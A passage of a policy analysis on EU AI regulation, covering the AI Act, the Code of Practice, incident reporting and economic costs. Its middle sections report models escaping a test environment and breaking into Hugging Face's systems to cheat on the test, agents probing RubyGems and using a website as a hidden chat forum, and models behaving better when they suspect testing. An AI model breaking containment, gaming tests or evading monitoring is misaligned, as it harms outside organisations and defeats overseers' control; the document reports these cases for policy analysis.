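OpenAI lobbied in the way Bradford describes. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as complying with California's requirements. The company had already accepted the European rules and wanted to avoid a second set. California did not adopt the idea.

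The safety frameworks in all these rules come from the companies' own policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany could all draw on the same documents.

### What companies have changed

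The broadest evidence is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis of disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act are based outside the EU. More of these are in the United States than in any other country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article that presents the figures as a sign of the law's global influence.

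The figures don't support a claim that strong. The 47% is a share of the companies that mention the Act, not of all the companies in the study. Any company with European customers has reason to mention the law, whether or not it changes anything for customers elsewhere. The same article acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by changing only their European services.

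The GDPR has plainly influenced AI developers' privacy policies. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of these policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries. They compared successive versions sentence by sentence and found 3,463 changes. Five developers, including China's DeepSeek, used the GDPR's term "data controller". A month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI explained its legal basis for using personal data.

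The AI Act, by contrast, had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral cited it, in a supplementary document. But this is a weak test of the Act, because the researchers stopped collecting documents in August 2025, the month the duties on general-purpose models began. Privacy policies also cover how companies use personal data, which is not the main subject of those duties.

AI companies still write different terms for different regions despite the GDPR, the best-known case of the Brussels effect. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe and that xAI moved its European privacy rights into an addendum. They also noticed OpenAI and Mistral replacing the names of particular laws with phrases such as "local law", which makes it harder to trace any one law's influence.

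The safety frameworks are better evidence, because they describe how a company tests models that it sells everywhere. They already contained much of what the Code requires. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 covered cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models acting on their own. The Code makes every signatory consider four very similar risks. The resemblance mostly shows that the Code's drafters learned from the companies.

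The companies had not settled on how to treat manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework. That July, the Code made "harmful manipulation" one of its four mandatory risks, and OpenAI and Google signed. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, which also applies outside Europe. The timing and wording suggest that the Code had some influence. But Google DeepMind had also been researching manipulation itself, and might have added the category without the Code.

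## Whether the European rules make frontier AI safer

The European rules have given the Commission more information about frontier models, but so far there is little evidence that they have made the models less dangerous. It is also early to judge, because the duties on developers began in August 2025 and the Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring them in the first year.

A law can make AI more transparent without making it safer. Since August 2026, for example, the AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic announced that, to comply with the Act, future Claude models would carry a watermark in their choice of words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). This is one of the law's clearest effects, but Lena-Maria Böswald, quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*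 (Soares, 2026), warns that chatbots can persuade even people who know they are talking to one. The duties for models with systemic risk are similarly limited, because a report about a dangerous capability reduces the danger only if someone then adds a safeguard, or delays or withdraws the model.

### Six ways the rules could reduce risk

| What the rules provide | How it could reduce risk | What would show an effect |
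|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment by the developer | The developer looks for dangers before release | It tests for a danger it used to ignore, or holds back a model because of the results |
| Outside evaluation | Outsiders find problems that the developer missed or played down | A developer changes a model or its safeguards after outside tests |
| Incident reports | The Commission can warn others and demand repairs | The Commission hears early, and developers fix the cause |
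| Security standards | Models become harder to steal and easier to contain | Fewer thefts and escapes, or better results when testers attack the defences |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can contradict what their employer declares | An investigation starts with an insider's report |
| Threat of losing the market | Ignoring the rules becomes expensive | A developer adds safeguards after the Commission objects |

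The most suggestive evidence that the rules have improved risk assessment is that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code of Practice made it a risk that signatories must assess. Most other changes are hard to attribute to the Code, because its drafters took so much from what companies were already doing. Comparing signatories with Meta, which did not sign, before and after August 2025 would be a weak test, because Meta has the same legal duties and differs from the others in many ways. Companies also send their full model reports to the AI Office in confidence and publish at most a summary, so outsiders can't easily see whether the assessments have improved.

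The Commission has not announced an outside evaluation of its own. Chris Canal, whose firm EquiStamp evaluates AI models, helped the EU and British governments design their approaches to AI. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, he says the EU wants several independent checks instead of relying on a company's own. He recommends starting with a specific threat, such as a biological weapon. Researchers use historical data to estimate the threat without AI, then measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. This method is a sensible way to measure a vague danger, but Canal does not cite a model that became safer because of it.

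The Commission opened a whistleblower channel in late 2025, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. Employees can use it to tell the AI Office directly about suspected breaches. Reports are confidential, so outsiders may never know whether the channel has helped. Its reach is also limited because European law can't easily protect employees in California.

The threat of losing the market may already have had some influence. Christoph argues that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could recall AI models. At about the same time, the leaders of several frontier laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen their safety work. It is hard to tell how much the Commission's threat mattered, because Anthropic's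 chief executive had just called for common standards and current and former employees were warning the public about the risks.

The threat's effect also depends on whether companies believe it. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, Donald Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction, and the companies know that.

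Incident reports and security standards have had a much harder test.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts, but was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data.

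Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a closed test environment, and Stan reports that they attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and a more capable unreleased model. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Sam Altman calling the break-in "a significant security incident". In a separate case that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

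OpenAI had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter a year earlier. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers must address, and the Hugging Face incident involved both. So signing the Code did not ensure that OpenAI could contain its models. The incident is weaker evidence against the law as a whole, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August and the number of escapes the Code may have prevented is unknown.

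At first, the public learned far more from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI, the developer. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points, a difference Forlini (2026) complained about in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI later published more, and METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, released an investigation in August. The AI Act requires OpenAI to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it did not require the company to give the public a full account.

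### How the Commission learned of it

OpenAI itself told the AI Office about the incident. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned online article, reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. The article does not say when they did so. If OpenAI reported before 16 July, the Commission knew who was responsible while Hugging Face was still trying to find out. If it reported a few days later, the Commission found out only shortly before the newspapers did. The Commission said little in public at the time, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

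*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since added its own reporting requirement. Australia has no general AI law. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal there in June 2026 and that the government heard about it only in September.

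But the European duty has serious gaps too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines such an incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
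- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Stolen credentials and access to some internal datasets don't fit this list easily. The Code is clearer because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A company outside the Code could more easily argue that it had nothing to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

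Other cases show how much a developer can leave unreported. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman said the AI Office knew about the case and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

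Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act may allow this, since neither case is known to have caused the kinds of harm that the Act lists. But a regulator that wants to prevent accidents needs to hear about near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting and disclosed further cases of its models misbehaving. Fortune reported in October that it had published 19 cases by the middle of that month, most of them from May or June. This is a real gain in transparency. The Commission had warned the industry earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously, but press coverage and the RubyGems researchers were also pushing OpenAI to be more open, so the Commission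 deserves only part of the credit.

### Tests before release and models used only in-house

Legislators exempted research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market so that companies and universities could experiment without the paperwork required for a finished product. They assumed that tests would stay inside the laboratory, but in July one led to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times investigation, the exemption makes it unclear whether the rules can be enforced in that case.

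The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether OpenAI's test falls into that category. Hugging Face's systems were real, but the Act defines such testing as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use. OpenAI had planned a closed test, and its models took it outside the laboratory.

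The two models may also have had different legal positions. OpenAI had started releasing GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June, so the exemption may not protect its tests of Sol, depending on when the company first offered the model in Europe. The second model was not on sale anywhere. The Commission might therefore be able to penalise OpenAI for its handling of Sol but not of the more capable second model, although the two escaped together. This is hard to defend as safety policy, because a model's ability to break into a computer does not depend on whether it is on sale.

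A developer may also keep a model in-house for months and use it to write software or do research. The Act's preamble says the duties on models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to build its next commercial one could argue that the rules do not apply, though the Commission could reply that such work is essential to the product.

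In-house models matter more as AI does more of AI development. Uuk cites Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund, who points out that Anthropic reports handing a growing share of its development work to AI. The AI Office included the automation of AI research in an update for its advisory forum in November, so it is at least watching the trend. California has gone further on in-house models with SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

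### Companies' own word, and the speed of change

The main criticism of the rules is that they rely on what companies say about themselves. A developer estimates how many computing operations its training uses, chooses its own limit for acceptable risk, runs most of the tests and decides which incidents are serious. In a November open letter, three non-profit groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) therefore asked the European Council, made up of the heads of the EU's national governments, for a way to check companies' claims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them, as did Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, two members of the European Parliament.

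The letter argues that systemic risk increased sharply in 2026 because new models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had become dangerously good at cyberattacks, and because AI systems had attacked European computers after escaping human control. It asks the EU to strengthen enforcement and to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. Uuk adds that the signatories expect these measures to benefit European companies. These critics want the Commission to enforce the AI Act, which suggests they think the law could work.

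*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the AI Act treats a model or system as a product with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. An agent, which plans and acts over long periods with little supervision, may behave very differently from one setting to the next. The paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were small, but the good results in Anthropic's offices had not predicted them. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work for The Future Society, so their paper and the open letter are not fully independent of each other.

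The European Commission says the existing definitions already cover agents. It says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the AI Office considers whether the model has systemic risk, and that the Code tells developers to take such abilities into account. It calls these views preliminary. In July the AI Office also explained to signatories how studying a model's actual use can be part of monitoring after release. That would help with agents that behave well in tests and badly later, but not in the Hugging Face case, where the failure happened during the test.

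Uuk reports that Axel Voss thinks the Commission works too slowly for AI. Voss also says it has neglected liability, the rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Other members of Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act. These would let a company such as Hugging Face sue for its own losses, so enforcement would not depend on a small office in Brussels noticing every problem. Liability would do less about catastrophes, because a developer can't pay more compensation than it can cover with what it owns.

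The criticism about speed partly concerns staffing. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement, which end in early February 2027 at the latest, to "set the tone for years".

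### What defenders say

Defenders of the rules can point out that after the summer's incidents, the AI Office could demand more information when the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered proved insufficient. A company that ignores a formal request risks a fine. The Commission has not published the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requests led to better containment or only to longer documents. Christoph had warned in May that enforcement might produce paperwork that satisfies the law without giving regulators safety information they can act on.

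The other defence is that a legal minimum protects companies' safety work from competition. A developer that spends two months on tests may lose customers to a rival that spends two weeks. Lehtonen argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings will encourage them to take more risks. Some companies' policies make allowances for competition. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

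The AI Office discussed clauses of this kind with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. According to Uuk, it said companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures. If the office enforces these limits, one careless release should not lead every other developer to lower its standards. Voluntary policies can't offer that assurance, because a company can rewrite them at any time.

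The minimum can still be low, because each company starts from limits it chose itself. No known case has yet tested whether a company would keep a safeguard that was driving customers away. The defence is plausible and is the best reason to expect the rules to reduce risk over time, but the only evidence for it so far is a statement at a meeting.

### Comparison with voluntary testing in Britain

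Britain has no such rules, but its government probably knows more than the EU about what the models can do. Experts at the AI Security Institute test leading models, often before release, with the developers' consent. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. The European rules have yet to produce similar evidence of outsiders finding a problem and the developer fixing it.

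The institute can also directly study some problems that the Commission has so far only asked about, such as whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. But neither government can fully trust test results, including those from tests that companies run under the Code, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

The European system is better at finding out what companies have done. A tester examining a finished model cannot learn from it that an earlier version escaped in May, or how the company responded. The Commission can ask about both. The European system also depends less on developers' goodwill, because the Commission can question companies that would refuse to work with the British institute.

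The British approach has probably given a government more useful knowledge so far for judging whether a new model is dangerous. It is also fragile. Canal told Axios that people he worked with in the British government had several times left for jobs at OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. If the institute found a serious danger that a developer declined to fix, ministers would have no dedicated AI law for keeping the model off the British market, while the Commission could order its withdrawal from the EU.

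## Whether the rules hold back European companies

EU digital rules have probably reduced American investment in young European companies and made data more expensive, but there is little evidence that they caused Europe's shortage of frontier developers. Most of what economists know comes from studying the GDPR, the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The AI Act is much newer, and its rules for high-risk systems, which would burden ordinary European companies most, do not apply until December 2027.

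### The case against the rules

Critics of the rules rely heavily on a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi counted about 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that complying with all of them diverts money from research to paperwork, though he also blamed weak capital markets and a fragmented single market. He noted that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Most of those years came before the GDPR took effect.

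Draghi went further in a speech in September 2025. He called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules and said the GDPR had raised data costs for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

Fixed costs hurt small companies most. If a rule costs every company €400,000, it takes 4% of turnover from a company with sales of €10 million and 0.004% from one with sales of €10 billion. After the political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE warned in a statement, *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?*, that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. It worried most about small software firms with no experience of product law, but added that the Act could still help AI in Europe "if done right".

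Uncertainty about a rule can hurt companies even before the rule applies. An investor who can't tell whether a product will be legal, or what compliance will cost, may offer less money or go elsewhere. Vestbee reported that more than thirty founders and venture investors made this argument about the AI Act in an open letter in 2025.

Overlapping laws add to both problems. Silicon Continent gives the example of an AI tutor that adapts to each pupil. The AI Act bans it from inferring pupils' emotions and requires human oversight, while the GDPR limits how much data it can collect and which decisions it can make alone. Laws can also conflict. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms open data to researchers, which TikTok complained in 2025 could breach the GDPR. *Europe's Tech Strategy* (Jamison, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets,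 notes that the Commission was already threatening fines while EU data protection authorities were still consulting on how the two laws fit together.

### Venture investment after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) provides the best evidence that EU rules deter investors. It compares venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere, before and after May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. This difference-in-differences method assumes that deals in both places would have followed the same trend without the law, so it attributes any new gap to the law. European start-ups received fewer deals and less money. The drop was largest for companies that were new, relied on data or sold to consumers.

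A PR Newswire press release about related work by Jia and Wagman put the drop at 26.1% for the monthly number of EU deals and 33.8% for the average amount per deal. It described these as short-run effects and left open whether they would last.

A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), examined deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the United States. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13.0%, but that fall was not statistically significant. American investors more often joined deals that a European investor led, probably because a local partner could judge the legal risk better.

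In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues also compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, which helps rule out a general slump in European investment as the cause. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

Data Catalyst, the group behind the press release, helped fund this research and presented the findings as a lesson for American privacy law, so it had an interest in the result. The NET Institute, which supports academic research on networks, also helped fund the 2018 version of the first study. Still, the effect is hard to dismiss because two different designs produced similar results.

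AI start-ups that handle personal data probably lost some American investors in the same way. But the follow-up's data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and American venture investment in Europe rose sharply in 2021. That rise doesn't prove the effect was temporary, because venture investment was booming in the United States too. The study measured a fall from an already low level. The EU had less venture capital than the United States decades before the GDPR, although *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) cites Jia, Jin and Wagman's 2021 study for the view that the GDPR is responsible for the gap.

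### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

The lost apps matter because nobody can predict well which apps will succeed, so a new cost eliminates good ideas along with weak ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers estimated that in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. The government of the German state of Baden-Württemberg paid for part of the research.

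Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google itself had removed many of the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps had to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The number of apps began to fall almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although the GDPR applied to its apps too. Europe brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

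This objection makes the figure of a third a poor estimate of the law's effect. Janßen and colleagues have better evidence from a survey that asked 650 German app developers about the law directly. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business. The GDPR probably did eliminate some useful apps, though far fewer than the figure of a third suggests.

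The study is of limited use for understanding AI companies. Small app teams and start-ups that build products on someone else's model can both try many ideas cheaply. A frontier developer makes a few very expensive attempts. Lacking the money for one large training run is a different problem from losing many cheap experiments.

### More expensive data

A third study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), used a large cloud provider's records on tens of thousands of companies between 2015 and 2021. It compared companies operating only in the EU with similar ones operating only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than would be expected from the American companies' records.

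From this, they estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by 22%. Draghi's figure of 20% probably comes from an earlier version of the same study. That figure is misleading on its own, because total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Data accounts for 23% of what a typical company spends on data and computing, so that combined spending rose by about 4%, and it is a small part of production costs. The increase still came to €18.1 billion a year across all the EU companies in the industries they studied.

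Larger companies had smaller cost increases, which supports the complaint that the rules are harder on small ones. The study may understate this, since it leaves out one-off expenses such as setting up a compliance department. It also leaves out multinationals, any effect on innovation and the benefits of privacy. One of its four authors works for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, and US public research grants supported another.

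AI developers spend a far larger share of their money on data and computing than the average company, so their costs may have risen by more than 0.6%. Demirer and colleagues also found that companies cannot easily replace data with extra computing, which suggests that more expensive data makes buying chips less worthwhile. But frontier developers train largely on public web pages. Their main problem with the GDPR is whether they may use the personal information on those pages at all, which a study of cloud bills can't measure.

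### The €31 billion estimate

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), the best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost, appeared three months after the Commission proposed the law. Mueller predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, an American technology policy group that receives money from technology companies.

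The estimate drew on the Commission's own impact assessment, which relied on a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. That study took an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated that meeting every requirement for high-risk systems would add €29,277, or about 17%. That is close to Mueller's "almost 20 percent", but it applies only to high-risk systems, and only if the company was doing none of the required work already. The average cost across all AI depends heavily on both assumptions:

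| Share of AI systems that are high-risk | Required work that companies already do | Added cost as a share of all AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 17% |
| One in three | None | 5.7% |
| One in ten | None | 1.7% |
| One in ten | Half | 0.9% |

In a reply published by CEPS (2021), researchers who had worked on the original study objected that the 17% was a maximum for a minority of systems. The Commission expected between 5% and 15% of systems to be high-risk. Mueller answered that this share would probably grow, because the Act's definitions were vague and regulators could add to the high-risk list. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them.

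Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also warned that a small or medium-sized company that "deploys" a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. Most of this is for a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking a company's own work. The CEPS study had estimated that a new one would cost up to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Commission replied that most companies that make AI already have such a system. The duty to have one also falls on the company that makes the AI, so a small firm that only uses a hiring tool would not have to pay for one.

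The objections to Mueller's estimate that investment would fall by almost 20% are convincing. A drop that large would require nearly all AI to be high-risk, or investors to react far more strongly than the added cost justifies. The warning about small companies is more plausible, because the high cost estimates could be about right for a start-up that has no quality system and whose only product is high-risk.

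Neither side was neutral. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’ from US* (2021) pointed out the industry ties of the Center's board members, and the Commission had paid for the study behind its own proposal. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist", but it also criticised the Commission's analysis and asked the Commission for more detail.

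In an article for The Parliament Magazine, DIGITALEUROPE has since estimated that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Over five years, that would be about half of Mueller's total. The association represents many of the companies that have to comply, so it has little reason to underestimate the cost. It puts the cost of EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year, about eighteen times as much. The 2021 estimates predate the rules for general-purpose models, so they don't include the costs of those rules to frontier developers.

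### Early evidence on the AI Act

Research on the AI Act is much weaker than research on the GDPR. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, found that AI patent applications grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States. But it compares the average for 2016–2020 with 2021 alone. The Commission only proposed the Act in 2021, so the data is far too early to capture any effect of it. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI, since laboratories keep much of their best work secret.

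The paper finds that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. It measures regulation with a general OECD index of how tightly countries regulate their product markets. The result counts against the idea that heavy regulation in general explains the gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the GDPR or the AI Act.

The paper's test of the GDPR is more useful because the EU did not heavily subsidise privacy technology while regulating it, as it did with AI and green energy. Privacy patents grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. When Tomić and Dragičević counted only patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which they treat as a sign of quality, the EU led by 71% to 44%. That reversal could mean the law discouraged trivial patents and encouraged good ones, or it could reflect more cooperation between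 neighbouring European countries.

They also dispute the claim that European talent is leaving, because Europeans account for only 3% to 4% of the inventors on American companies' AI patents. But the data classify inventors by where they live, so a French engineer who moves to San Francisco counts as American. The figure therefore leaves out Europeans who have moved to the United States.

Investment and hiring figures give a mixed picture:

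- European AI start-ups raised 55% more in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from the venture firm Balderton Capital that BeBeez reported. Stanford HAI found growth of only 7% for the whole year, so a single good quarter is weak evidence. Balderton also invests in such companies.
- *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) followed an index of AI hiring in 27 countries. The median was negative from 2021 to 2023 and then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. Hiring therefore picked up as the AI Act entered into force, but the paper warns that the index measures shifts between kinds of jobs.
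- The number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States between 2021 and 2023, as critics of the Act would expect. The boom that followed ChatGPT began in the same period and was centred on California, which makes the cause hard to identify.

In a 2025 survey of small technology companies, a third of European developers said they had removed or weakened features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they had not, according to Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The main reasons were data handling and safety checks. Data handling falls mostly under the GDPR. Some of the lost features may also have been ones the law was meant to stop.

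### Products that came late

European companies and consumers have had to wait for several well-known AI products. Companies often blame "European regulation" in general, but different laws were responsible:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and the United Kingdom | GDPR; the Irish regulator wanted more information |
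| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and began a limited one in March 2025 | GDPR; a dispute over training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta's licence has excluded companies based in the EU since 2024 | Mainly GDPR, though Meta blamed unpredictable regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |
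| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, over two months after the United States | OpenAI did not name a law; the United Kingdom waited equally long |

The AI Act was not the main cause in any case where a company or regulator gave a specific reason for a delay. Most of these delays also began before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied in August 2025. The law does ban some products, such as software that reads employees' emotions.

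Apple may have reasons for the delay beyond the one it gives. The Digital Markets Act requires it to let rivals' products work with its phones, which Apple says would endanger users' privacy. But Apple also profits from keeping rivals out, and a delay puts pressure on the Commission. Whatever the reason, European users go without the feature for a few months.

The Centre for the Governance of AI found that 11% of model releases were delayed or withheld in the EU, compared with 7% in the United Kingdom, which has a similar privacy law but no AI Act. Most of the EU delays therefore probably have causes that the two markets share, such as privacy law or a company's decision to launch at home first. The difference of four percentage points is a rough guide to how much the EU's other laws might add.

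### When rules can help

Well-designed rules can also create markets. In the early 1990s, Europe required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while American companies used several competing ones. Nokia and Ericsson could sell the same equipment across the continent, and they became world leaders. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can also help companies compete by pushing them to find better ways of working. There is fairly good evidence that such rules redirect innovation, but economists still dispute whether they make companies more productive overall.

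Supporters of the AI Act hope it will make customers trust AI enough to buy more of it. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that applying the Act would reduce Europe's reliance on American suppliers, but only if the EU also reforms its capital markets.

Meyers and de Streel set out when such hopes are realistic. They wrote their September 2026 paper for CERRE, a Brussels research centre, with support from Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com and several national regulators. They reject both general deregulation and the idea that regulation naturally produces innovation. Their main conditions are:

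- The rule corrects a specific market failure, such as a dominant company blocking rivals or companies waiting for each other to adopt a standard.
- Companies have a realistic alternative to what they do now. A carbon price works because they can switch to cleaner energy.
- The rule is strict enough to change behaviour but not so strict that companies give up. Studies of environmental rules often find that innovation first rises with strictness and then falls.
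- Companies can choose how to reach the goal, and have enough time to do it.
- Regulators give clear guidance without turning it into another set of compulsory rules.

The AI Act's rules for models meet some of these conditions. Large-scale accidents are a market failure, since most of the harm would fall on others rather than the developer. The Code of Practice also lets companies set their own limits for acceptable risk. But Meyers and de Streel criticise the Commission for promising closer scrutiny of companies that don't sign the Code, which makes a voluntary document feel compulsory. They later list this difference in scrutiny as a useful reward for cooperation, so they seem undecided about it.

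They are more sceptical that Europe's own industry will benefit. The Commission hoped the GDPR would create a European industry for privacy technology, but American companies now lead that market because they had more risk capital and could hire and dismiss staff more easily. Bradford's best example of innovation under the GDPR also benefited an American company. As The Regulatory Review summarises it, Apple responded to the law by letting users stop apps from tracking them, and gained an advantage in advertising because it kept access to data that other companies lost.

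The AI Act could end the same way. If customers come to value proof that a model is safe, OpenAI and Google can afford to supply it at least as easily as Mistral. European companies would have a better chance in products such as medical devices, where they already have customers and experience with safety rules. But the EU has postponed the requirements longest for those products, so any such benefit is still years away.

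### Building models and using them

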